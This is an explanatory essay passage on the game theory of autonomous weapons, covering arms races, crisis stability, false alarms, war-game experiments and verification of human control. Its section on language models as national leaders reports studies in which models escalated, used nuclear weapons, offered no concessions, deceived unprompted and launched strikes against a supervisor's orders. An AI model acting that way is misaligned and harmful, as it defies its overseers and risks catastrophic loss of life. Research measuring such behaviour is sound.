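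Retaliation can deter cheating only if the rival knows what provoked it and how to make it stop. *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024) simulates a leading and a rising nation over 30 years. About 40 per cent of the runs produced an arms race, defined as a rise in a nation's defence spending of more than 50 per cent within five years. Races were more likely when both nations reacted quickly to each other. This doesn't show that quick retaliation undermines restraint under an agreement, because the simulated nations have no agreement to protect and can't negotiate. Each buys more weapons when it sees a gap, so a fast reaction only gives the other side a new gap to close.

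Wilmes and van Waas also tested a joint cap on autonomy that let weapons act only after human approval. Arms races fell to 29 per cent of runs, but the leading nation won 12 per cent of them, compared with 26 per cent without the cap. The leader could no longer make up for smaller numbers with better software, and in the model its ethical standards required more operators per weapon. A leading state that expected this result would value mutual restraint less, so the threat of losing it would be a weaker deterrent.

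### A third state

Two states that could sustain mutual restraint on their own may fail to do so because of a third. Suppose each of three states has two rivals, and its payoffs from the two rivalries add up. A state can't automate against one rival and show restraint toward the other, because the same drones face both. The invented payoffs therefore depend on how many of the three states show restraint.

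| States that restrain | Payoff to each state that restrains | Payoff to each state that automates |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0 | – |
| Two | −5 | 4 |
| One | −10 | −1 |
| None | – | −6 |

Call the states A, B and C, and suppose that C always automates. If A and B both show restraint, each gets −5 per period. If A cheats, it gets −1 for one period, and after B retaliates everyone gets −6. Retaliation now takes only 1 point per period from A instead of 3, because C's weapons have already lowered the payoff from restraint. Restraint between A and B is therefore stable only if δ is at least 0.8, twice the earlier threshold.

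If C became more dangerous, so that restraining against it lost A and B 7 points each instead of 5, no amount of patience would sustain their restraint. Each would get −7 if both restrained and −6 if both automated, so neither would fear the other's retaliation. They might still keep their bargain if each could automate only against C, for instance with defences fixed along C's border. That is hard to arrange with mobile weapons. Drones that India bought with China in mind, for example, could also threaten Pakistan.

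States can agree that restraint becomes binding only once enough of them have joined. Without this rule, the first state to restrain gets −10 while the others automate. If the agreement takes effect only when all three join, a state risks nothing by signing. Each state also knows that its refusal would leave everyone at −6 instead of 0.

A lower requirement works less well in this example. If two members are enough, they get −5 each and the state outside gets 4, so every state wants to be the one that stays out. But requiring all states to join gives each a veto, and a single government that prefers general automation can block the rest. A compromise would require only the states whose weapons would put the others at too great a disadvantage if they showed restraint. Such a rule removes the danger of going first, but members can cheat later, so they still need patience and a fair chance of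 detecting cheating.

### Can talk help?

So far, each state has known what the other stood to gain. In practice, governments are often unsure, and doubt alone can start an arms race. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, modelled two countries that each decide once, at the same time, whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of building but not the other's. Nearly every government prefers that neither builds, as in a stag hunt, but a few have such low costs that they would build regardless of what the other did.

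Let g = 0.2, l = 5 and e = 0, and let each government's own cost c be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 4. Only the 5 per cent of governments with c below 0.2 would build regardless. But a government with a slightly higher cost will also build, because it can't rule out facing one of them. That raises the share to 11 per cent, and fear of this larger group leads governments with somewhat higher costs to build too. The share then rises to 18, 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100 per cent. An arms race is certain, although in at least 90 per cent of pairs both governments would have preferred to avoid it.

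This chain reaction stops if governments with fairly low costs are rare enough, because governments with slightly higher costs then have little reason to be afraid. It also requires each country to be unsure of the other's cost. If everyone knew one country's cost, and it wasn't unusually low, each country could hold back unless the other was a committed builder.

It isn't obvious that talking would help. Every government wants its rival to disarm, whatever it plans to do itself, so a peaceful message might mean nothing. Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless found a way for talk to carry information. Each government sends a conciliatory or an aggressive message before it decides:

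- Governments with high costs send the conciliatory message and mean it.
- Committed builders, along with others whose costs are very low, send it too, because it gives them the best chance of facing an unarmed rival.
- Governments with fairly low costs send the aggressive message. They care most about matching whatever the rival does, and this message lets them know what the rival will do next.

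If both countries send aggressive messages, neither builds, because each infers that a committed builder would have pretended to be peaceful. If only one sends an aggressive message, both build. If both send conciliatory messages, most governments hold back, which they can do because the governments in the middle of the chain reaction have identified themselves. If committed builders are rare enough, the probability of an arms race falls from one to almost zero. A few peaceful governments still get exploited, as Britain was, in the paper's account, after its 1935 naval accord with Hitler.

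In the model, talk can work, but through a peculiar sequence in which two governments threaten each other and then both stand down. The paper cites Ronald Reagan as a hawk who later reached arms control agreements, though one president is thin support for such a precise pattern of messages. The model also has an equilibrium in which both governments ignore what the other says. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, gives a separate reason to take diplomatic statements seriously. In his model, an adversary's statements can change what a threatened state believes about the adversary's intentions, and the threatened state can do more than back down or stand firm. A hostile statement can then hurt the state that makes it, because the other side may arm or look for allies.

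Talk is most promising where g is small, as in the stag hunt over swarms. It can't help in a prisoner's dilemma. It also can't stop a race that begins with faulty warnings, because both governments may be sincere and still misread the same radar track. For drones that hunt supply trucks in a long war, where g probably exceeds c on both sides, restraint would have to depend on detecting violations and retaliating.

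## What happens in a crisis between fast weapons?

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) used the example of an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night to explain how two states could start a war that neither wanted. Neither man wants to shoot, but each may do so because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling asked whether each side's fear could increase the other's even if both were rational. Unintended escalation makes up most of the joint cost e in the weapons model, so the answer affects how much two states risk when both automate.

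### When waiting becomes too dangerous

Suppose two states in a crisis must each decide whether to wait or strike. The payoffs are invented, and each cell lists the first state's payoff first.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **State waits** | 0, 0 | −10, −3 |
| **State strikes** | −3, −10 | −6, −6 |

This is a stag hunt, though the states are now choosing whether to strike rather than whether to keep human approval. Both states waiting is an equilibrium, because a state that strikes alone gets −3 instead of 0. Both striking is also an equilibrium, because a state that waits while its rival strikes gets −10 instead of −6.

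If a state puts the chance of a rival strike at p, it expects to lose 10p by waiting and 3(1 − p) + 6p, or 3 + 3p, by striking. It should therefore wait only if 10p is less than 3 + 3p, which means p is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

If faster weapons raise the loss from being struck first to 20, the threshold falls to 3/17, or about 18 per cent. A state that sees a one in four chance of attack would have waited before but would now strike, even though neither government has become more hostile.

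Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) and used it to judge new weapons, including American missiles proposed for fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles would have made an American first strike more damaging, but a Soviet surprise attack could have destroyed them on the ground. Each side would have gained more by going first, so both thresholds would have fallen. Attack drones parked in the open are also both powerful and vulnerable. Johnson warns in *Artificial intelligence, drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare* that autonomous swarms will create more "use-them-or-lose-them" situations between nuclear-armed powers.

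Speed is dangerous here mainly because forces are vulnerable. If shelters and dispersal cut the loss from being struck first from 10 to 7, the threshold rises from 3/7 to 3/4. If they cut it to 6, waiting is never worse than striking, however likely the attack. Fast automatic defences can also reduce this loss, but they can shield an attacker from retaliation too. If they reduced the loss from striking first from 3 to 1, and the loss from being struck first stayed at 10, the threshold would drop from 3/7 to 1/5.

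### How fear feeds on itself

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, found that between calculating opponents, a small risk of attack does not grow because each side fears the other's fear. Suppose both states know that each has a 20 per cent chance of attacking by mistake. If a state would lose 10 from being struck first, this risk is below the threshold above which it would strike first itself. Both can see that neither has reason to strike, so the risk stays at 20 per cent. If the loss would be 20, the risk is above the threshold and both strike at once. If only one state's risk of a mistake is too high, its rival strikes in self-defence, and the first state, expecting this, strikes too.

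A gradual spiral requires an additional factor, which Schelling identified as imperfect warning systems. Such a system may mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or the reverse. On a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A frightened state will fire on less evidence, which makes a mistaken attack more likely. Its rival then has more to fear and lowers its own standard of evidence.

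Suppose each state's chance of a mistaken attack is 2 percentage points plus half of its rival's chance. Both chances then settle at 4 per cent. If the fraction is nine-tenths instead of half, both settle at 20 per cent, above the threshold of 3/17 (about 17.6 per cent). The same 2-point risk can therefore stay small or lead to war, depending on how strongly each side reacts to the other.

Both states could gain by making their systems less sensitive, but Schelling saw that an agreement to do so would be hard to enforce, because the settings are largely rules for future decisions that the other side can't observe. Automated weapons have the same problem, since two launchers that look identical may fire at different levels of confidence, and an update could change that level across a whole force overnight.

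Preparations for defence can also look like the start of an attack. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026), Schelling described how railways and army reserves made mobilisation in 1914 hard and dangerous to stop. A state may create a similar difficulty if it launches a drone swarm to avoid losing it on the ground. The drones can stay up only as long as their batteries or fuel last, and the rival can't tell whether they will attack before they land.

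### False alarms add up

Suppose a network of automated weapons handles 1,000 alerts a day and makes, on average, one wrongful attack per 10,000 alerts. The chance of at least one wrongful attack in a day is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5 per cent. A human reviewer who stops nine in ten of them cuts that to about 1 per cent. Over a 30-day crisis, the chance is about 95 per cent without the reviewer and 26 per cent with the reviewer.

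These figures assume that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one alert doesn't make other mistakes more likely. That may not hold for weapons that run the same software, because they can all make the same mistake at once. If errors came only in groups of ten, at the same average rate, the daily chance of any error would fall to about 1 per cent, but a day with an error would bring ten wrongful attacks. A rival might accept that a single attack was an accident, but ten at once would look like an offensive.

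The reviewer's errors may not be independent either. A thousand alerts spread evenly over a day come about 86 seconds apart, but in a crisis hundreds may arrive within minutes. The reviewer may also have only the faulty sensor data that caused the weapon's error, as the Patriot crew did in 2003. If the reviewer stops half of the wrongful attacks, the daily chance that at least one gets through is about 4.9 per cent.

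Most mistaken attacks wouldn't start a war. The Patriot shootdowns didn't lead to fighting between the United States and Britain. The same mistake against a rival that already expects an attack would be much more dangerous.

The best-known case of a person stopping a false alarm dates from 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, reported an American nuclear attack with five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead. By Rodriguez's account, he reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more missiles. Petrov had no better sensor than Oko and relied on his own idea of how a war would begin.

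Oko didn't use machine learning, and newer software might classify the signals better. But Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that there are no real nuclear attacks to train it on, so developers would have to use simulated ones. He also worries that a future officer in Petrov's position might trust the machine too much to overrule it. Scharre told Rodriguez that nobody could properly check such a system's accuracy. His example of how human incentives can corrupt a warning system was the Soviet VRYAN system, which in the 1980s collected possible signs of a surprise American attack, such as growing stocks in blood banks. KGB officers had an incentive to file reports whether or not they had found anything, so the system ran on bad data.

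### Could there be a flash war?

If both sides automate, one side's mistaken attack may trigger an automatic response from the other. Scharre calls the extreme case a "flash war", in which weapons react to each other so fast that people struggle to control the escalation. For example, one patrol might misread a manoeuvre and fire. The other would return fire, and nearby units on both sides would join in before either commander knew who had started it. Scharre imagines thousands of drones fighting along a front while people adjust the drones' general instructions, like coaches on the sidelines.

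Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, also argue that autonomous weapons will make crises less stable, and warn of escalation from peace to war and from conventional to nuclear war. They draw on a 1985 definition by the US Office of Technology Assessment, which counted weapons as destabilising if they added strong incentives to start a nuclear attack in a crisis, especially to attack before there was time to collect reliable information. On that view, faster weapons can be dangerous even if they are no more destructive, because they leave less time to discover a mistake.

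The name "flash war" comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Automated trading added to the fall. The crash showed that programs could interact to produce a result that none of their owners intended. The same could happen to two armies that had each tested their software carefully, because neither could test it against the other's.

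But trading programs meet in one electronic market and can respond within milliseconds, while weapons have to cross physical distance, so the comparison fits cyber operations better. A drone flying at 100 km/h needs six minutes to cover 10 kilometres, and it can't keep attacking after it has used its explosives. Clashes between drones would therefore have gaps in which commanders could order a halt, provided they still had a link. A local fight also can't turn into an invasion unless people order one or have given the software authority to widen its attacks.

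In other respects, the comparison understates the danger of war. Share prices recovered partly because low prices attract buyers, whereas losses in war tend to bring retaliation. Exchanges cancelled some of the most extreme trades of 2010, but states cannot undo the sinking of a ship. Markets also have automatic trading halts, while Scharre says there is no good way to call a timeout in war. A flash war would probably spread more slowly than a flash crash and be much harder to reverse.

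### Letting a machine retaliate

A state may remove human approval to convince its rival that nobody can stop retaliation after an attack. Retaliation often hurts the state that carries it out, so the rival may expect a person making that decision to back down.

Suppose that if a rival seizes an island and the owner does nothing, the rival gains 2 and the owner loses 4. If the owner retaliates, each side loses 40 in a wider war. An official deciding after the seizure would rather lose 4 than 40, so the threat to retaliate isn't credible and the rival takes the island. A machine that always retaliates deters the rival if the rival knows about it and believes that nobody can switch it off.

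Schelling took this logic further by imagining a box that spins a roulette wheel once a day and sets off total war if a certain number comes up. It keeps running until the other side gives in, and its owner can't stop it. He suggested that a more automatic device might even be less risky, because the enemy would have less reason to prolong the danger by testing the owner's nerve. The argument works only if the enemy can give in quickly and understands what it must do.

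A machine that retaliates against real attacks may also retaliate after a false alarm. In the island example, the machine saves its owner 4 points by deterring the seizure, but the owner loses 40 if a false alarm starts the war. The machine is therefore worth having only if the chance of such a false alarm is below 10 per cent. If every wrongful attack in the earlier alert calculation started the war, that chance would pass 10 per cent on the second day.

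A human reviewer would reduce the danger but might also block retaliation against a real attack. Deterrence could survive this. The rival gains 2 from an unanswered seizure and loses 40 from a war, so a 5 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. A reviewer who blocked retaliation against nine in ten real attacks would still leave a 10 per cent chance. Schelling argued that an uncertain threat can work if the rival believes the final result is partly outside the threatening side's control. Deterrence is therefore a weaker reason to remove people completely than the original example suggests.

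The usual historical example of automated retaliation is Perimeter, a Soviet nuclear command system from the Cold War. Horowitz writes that, by most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it would notify the General Staff and wait for a response. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets to pass on the order to attack the United States. Researchers disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. If the usual account is right, the system would pass on authority and orders rather than launch every missile by itself.

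Perimeter is also a doubtful example of a commitment, because a machine can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. Its main benefit may have been to assure Soviet leaders that their forces would respond even if an attack killed them. Leaders with that assurance have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Automated retaliation could therefore calm a crisis by making it safer to wait, but it would also add the danger that the machine might retaliate by mistake.

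### Fear of losing control

Horowitz argued in a 2019 article and in a talk, GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, that governments have reasons to avoid weapons they can't control, and that this slows their adoption. A commander wants a weapon that attacks when the plan requires it and stops when the plan changes. The speed that makes an autonomous weapon attractive also makes it frightening, because the faster it acts, the less chance anyone has to correct it.

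Altmann and Sauer, who are much more worried about these weapons, accept part of this argument. They note that armed forces have a reason to keep a person in the decision, because software could kill friendly troops faster than people can intervene. Friendly fire raises c and escalation raises e, so fear of either gives a state a reason for restraint even after a rival has automated.

This fear restrains a government only if its officials notice the danger. Horowitz describes "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when people think it works better than it does. Officials may then underestimate c and e just when the software is least reliable. Later they may distrust a system that has become dependable. War games can test some of these reactions, but governments can't know in advance how a real crisis will change them.

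For nuclear weapons, Horowitz expects the outcome to depend mainly on whether a state believes its forces could survive a first strike and retaliate. A state with missile submarines that its rival can't find has little to gain from a hasty response, so the fear of losing control should outweigh the desire for speed. He notes that France, China, Britain and the United States have all said they won't let AI make key decisions about using nuclear weapons. Those promises are easiest to keep for a state that can wait without risking its ability to retaliate. A state with a few missiles at known sites has more reason to automate its warning or retaliation, because a surprise attack might leave it with nothing to fire.

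The same reasoning applies to conventional weapons, though they vary more. Fear of surprise should outweigh fear of losing control where one attack could destroy most of a force within minutes, as with aircraft parked in the open near a hostile border. The reverse should hold where forces are dispersed and a mistake could start a larger war, as in a peacetime patrol between nuclear powers. Automated retaliation is most tempting to a government that doubts its leaders would survive an attack, or suspects that its rival doubts their resolve.

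A state has less to fear from waiting if its forces are harder to destroy. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling argued for forces that can survive an attack and respond with care and control. An army with such forces can leave an alert unanswered for ten minutes while someone checks whether it is real. A hotline can also help a state explain a stray shot before the other side responds.

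## What have experiments and war games found?

Game theory assumes that players respond to payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how far people do so in a race between two companies. The researchers recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific and analysed the choices of the 338 who provided usable data. About 44 per cent of these came from South Africa and 11 per cent from Poland.

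### The race game

In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a company forward one step and unsafe development 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose safe development and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose unsafe development. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

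Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a 60 per cent maximum, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk.

Suppose each player must pick one of two strategies for the whole race, always safe or always unsafe. The table gives a player's average payoff, where r is the maximum risk.

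| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe** | 121.6 × (1 − r) | 68 × (1 − r) |

Unsafe play earns more than safe play against a safe rival if r is below about 0.515, and against an unsafe rival if r is below about 0.921. Unsafe play by both is therefore the only equilibrium below 0.515, and safe play by both is the only one above 0.921. Both outcomes are stable between those values, which makes the game a stag hunt. The groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent were in this range. At 10 per cent the game was Deadlock, because two unsafe players earned slightly more than two safe ones.

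These ranges cover only the two unconditional strategies. A player who can change course beats an always-safe rival by playing unsafe in the first round and safe from then on. The half-step lead wins the prize, and in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, one unsafe round carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. With these added, always playing safe was not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium was for both players to start safe and copy each other, which produces safe play throughout. At 10 and 60 per cent, the equilibria still led to unsafe play.

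### What participants did

Fernández Domingos and Han found that, from the second round on, participants chose unsafe development about 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent. The figure was 64 per cent in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later. Before collecting data, they had predicted that people would play safe more often at 90 per cent than at 60.

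The lack of a difference is surprising given the payoffs. At 60 per cent, a player limited to the two unconditional strategies should play safe only if at least 68 per cent sure that the rival will too. At 90 per cent, being 3 per cent sure is enough. Participants could change their choice every round, so these thresholds don't apply to them exactly, but people who followed the payoffs closely would probably have responded to such a large change. Participants' general taste for risk, measured beforehand by a choice between gambles, didn't predict their choices either.

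The rival's last move was a better predictor. In the main analysis, a participant who had just played safe in a roughly level race had about 1.9 times the odds of playing unsafe if the rival had just played unsafe. In the analysis planned before the experiment, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some pairs may simply have been more inclined to play unsafe throughout.

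The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step that a participant was behind was associated with about a one-third increase in the odds of playing unsafe. That estimate was barely significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left out participants' first-round choices. Among participants who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, being further behind was associated with lower estimated odds of playing unsafe. The study did not randomly assign participants to fall behind, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting these associations as cause and effect.

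If the pattern holds for states, an agreement to keep human approval may be most fragile when one side thinks it is falling behind. The experiment leaves out two important features of the weapons problem. In the experiment, the loser of the race is safe from setbacks, while an army that loses an arms race may be destroyed. Two unsafe players also create no extra danger for each other, so the joint cost e is zero.

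### A war game with human commanders

Several years earlier, RAND ran a war game in which players commanded forces with AI and autonomous systems in a conventional conflict. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes the game. Players could choose how autonomously their systems operated, and the speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended, which is the kind of harm that e represents.

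Players also changed the autonomy settings to show resolve. Giving up control can make a threat more credible, as with automated retaliation, so a state may have a political reason to automate a weapon even if this doesn't make it more effective. But the signal works only if the rival can see the setting, and that is hard to do with real weapons.

The game also suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, plausibly because an attack on a crewed ship kills people and so makes a strong response more likely. Yet RAND found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment to an ally. Both findings are tentative because a single war game, though it can reveal a way for a crisis to go wrong, can't be used to estimate how likely that is. Measuring how much of the escalation came from automation would also require a matching game in which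 people approved every attack.

### Language models as national leaders

Language models can play a war game many times at little cost. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each model played all eight fictional countries in a game lasting 14 simulated days. The games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. Every day, each country picked from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and another language model described the consequences.

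All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to enter arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) adds that none of them de-escalated over the course of a simulation. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. Rivera and colleagues cautioned that their prompts probably affected the results. They kept GPT-4-Base, which lacked the usual safety training, separate when comparing models because it didn't represent the products companies sell.

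Later models behaved similarly. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 newer models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5. They found catastrophic actions and deception that nobody had asked for, including nuclear strikes that some models launched against a supervisor's orders. They also found that models with stronger reasoning were no safer.

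In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated 21 crises between two nuclear-armed states. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the intention. The 30 actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software sometimes replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and the opponent couldn't tell when this had happened.

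At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. It lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, usually after showing restraint while its opponent escalated. With a deadline, it won six of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. This resembles the way cooperation can collapse in a repeated game once players know which round is the last. But the deadlines were part of particular stories, such as a threat to a regime's survival, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect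 of the story.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer than tactical nuclear use. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule turned a lesser nuclear action into a full exchange. In one case, it had ordered what it called "strictly limited" strikes on military targets. These cases show how a small failure can turn a dangerous decision into a catastrophe, but they are weak evidence of how often that would happen, because Payne set the chance of an accident.

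Newer models, at least up to the three in Payne's study, still escalate in these simulations. It is harder to say whether they are more aggressive than their predecessors. Nuclear use was rare in Rivera and colleagues' games and nearly universal in Payne's, but Payne started with two nuclear powers already in a crisis and had them compete for victory. In some prompts, he also told the models that an opportunity might not come again. A fair comparison would put old and new models through the same game.

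Payne's results also depended heavily on which models played. In one scenario about an alliance, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats and ended in 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in the same scenario, the game lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling.

### A choice about limiting autonomous weapons

GT-HarmBench, the benchmark by Cobben and colleagues, includes the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which a fictional defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or deploy them rapidly. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose rapid deployment.

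Each model's choice was consistent with its wider record. Cobben and colleagues gave 15 models 1,535 scenarios about AI risks, and the models made the choice with the highest total payoff for both sides 61 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentages for the three games most relevant to weapons.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 70 | 92 |
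| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 31 | 91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 85 | 91 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 20 | 54 |
| Average of all 15 | 47 | 57 | 77 |

Gemini 3 Flash came closest to the theory. It usually refused to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation is never the best reply, and usually cooperated in a stag hunt, where it is the best reply to cooperation. GPT-5.2 did the reverse. Relying on one type of test can be misleading. Both models made the jointly best choice in 91 per cent of the Chicken scenarios, yet neither offered any concessions in Payne's crises.

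A model with a high score could still give a defence minister bad advice. In the main results, each model played against itself, so a model that favoured limits usually met a rival that did too. If Claude Opus 4.5 had advised one country on autonomous weapons and Grok 4.1 Fast the other, Claude's country would have got its worst outcome. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, scores fell by 6 percentage points on average, and the most cooperative models accounted for most of the drop.

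The models' restraint also depended on how the researchers described the choice. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the share of jointly best choices by nearly 11 percentage points. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the numbers, the models chose the equilibrium action in about 91 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. An official who consults a model about a weapon could therefore get different advice depending on whether the model is given a written briefing or a table of payoffs.

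Cobben and colleagues then told six models that some institution existed to help the players cooperate. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side improved the results by 31 points, while binding contracts improved them by only 3. In Chicken, contracts raised the share of games ending in the worst outcome from 6 to 38 per cent, as models often pressed ahead when they learned that the other side would give way. Non-binding messages raised the share to 26 per cent. Pressing ahead fits the logic of Chicken, where a state that expects its rival to hold back has more reason to automate. But the models only had to read that a mediator or contract existed, whereas states would have to create one and trust it.

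### From players to governments

Participants in the race experiment had two minutes for each decision and competed for a £2 prize. A government may spend years deciding whether to field a weapon, with advice from officers, lawyers and allies, and its mistakes can kill people. Experienced players can bring some of that expertise to a war game, but they know that nobody will die if they escalate, so they may take risks that they would avoid in office.

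The designer's choice of payoffs can also decide the result. If the prize in the race experiment had been 20 points instead of 100, the highest maximum risk at which there are two equilibria would have fallen from about 92 per cent to 81 per cent. Safe play would then have been the only equilibrium at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, for players limited to the two unconditional strategies. Nobody knows the corresponding numbers for a drone that attacks without approval, and an experiment can't supply them. An experiment can test how players respond to given payoffs, and comparisons within one experiment are more useful for this than the overall rate of unsafe play.

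Language models are a poor substitute for leaders in at least one respect. No state has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis between great powers, but Payne's models did so in almost every game. Payne suggests that they may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, or may have learned from Cold War writing that treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. He also suggests that real leaders may just have been lucky in the few such crises there have been, and that the restraint of the past 80 years may be less secure than it looks.

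A model's behaviour matters directly if a government asks it for advice. Rivera and colleagues warned that officials might come to follow a model's recommendations with little thought, leaving it effectively in charge. A defence ministry that planned to use a model for advice would need to test that exact model with realistic briefings and deadlines, since a test of GPT-5.2 without a deadline would have missed its most dangerous behaviour.

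## Can anyone verify that a human is in control?

Players in the race experiment saw each other's choice after every round, but a defence ministry can't see whether a rival's drones wait for human approval, because the same drone may be able to attack with or without it. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that if a weapon can already find, track and rank targets, making it fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a software switch. Just Security notes that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously but that armed forces field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone".

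An inspector who took such a drone apart could establish that it can attack without approval. The parties to an agreement would also need to know whether its owner has enabled that mode, whether a person approved a particular attack, and whether that person had the time and information to judge it, but the inspector couldn't learn these things from the hardware.

Gubrud and Altmann point out that a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to check, because most of them have no room for a crew. But around 40 countries have armed uncrewed aircraft, according to *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024), and few are likely to give them up.

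### Sealed records of each approval

Gubrud and Altmann belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons. They thought it virtually impossible to prove that software has no autonomous mode, so they proposed checking attacks afterwards:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands given, a view of the operator's hands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
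2. When the operator orders an attack, a tamper-proof device calculates a *hash* of the last stretch of that record and stores it with the time. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design would be public.
3. The console sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fires.
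4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the hashes and check that the boxes work. The state keeps the full records.
5. If someone alleges that a weapon attacked by itself, the organisation asks for the record and checks it against the hash.

This would expose an attack that nobody ordered, a weapon that fired before the order, and a record that somebody changed later. It could also clear an innocent state after a stray attack, which would prevent some of the false alarms that weaken deterrence. Each entry would need about 40 bytes of storage for a common type of hash and a time stamp, so the entries for three months of strikes by Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces would fill only 17 megabytes.

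The easiest way to cheat is to have a soldier press the button whenever the software proposes a target, since every hash would still match. Investigators who opened the records might notice a long series of two-second approvals, but only if they had a reason to look. Gubrud and Altmann would also require commanders to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. That would rule out many systems in which software picks out targets and a person confirms them.

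The scheme works better for an aircraft that fires a missile and flies home than for a drone that explodes on impact, because the explosion destroys the drone's glass box. Jamming could also stop the hash from reaching the drone, so an honest state might look guilty. The state could reduce this risk by sending the hash as soon as the pilot marks the target, before the drone enters the jammed zone. A state could still use weapons that it never registered.

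Records would still help, because outsiders now have to guess. A sealed record could have settled the dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya, if the Libyan government had kept one and agreed to share it.

Gubrud and Altmann say anyone who stole the hashes would get only gibberish. But the time stamps stored with them would show when and how often a state attacks, unless the state encrypted those too. Opening a record would expose far more, including what the weapon's sensors can see and how its operators work.

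States might accept a duty, under another name, to keep such records. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates in Geneva to preserve provisions that autonomous weapons be "predictable, reliable, traceable, and explainable". "Traceable" could come to require keeping sealed records, though the word alone doesn't oblige anyone to show them to an inspector.

### Consoles and data links

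Inspectors could also visit control stations. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, propose routine inspections wherever states develop, test, build, store or deploy remotely controlled weapons. Inspectors could compare the number of consoles with the number of drones a unit plans to launch at once. A unit with ten consoles and 1,000 drones probably doesn't intend to approve each attack. Inspectors could also check that a console requires one deliberate action to select a target and another to attack it.

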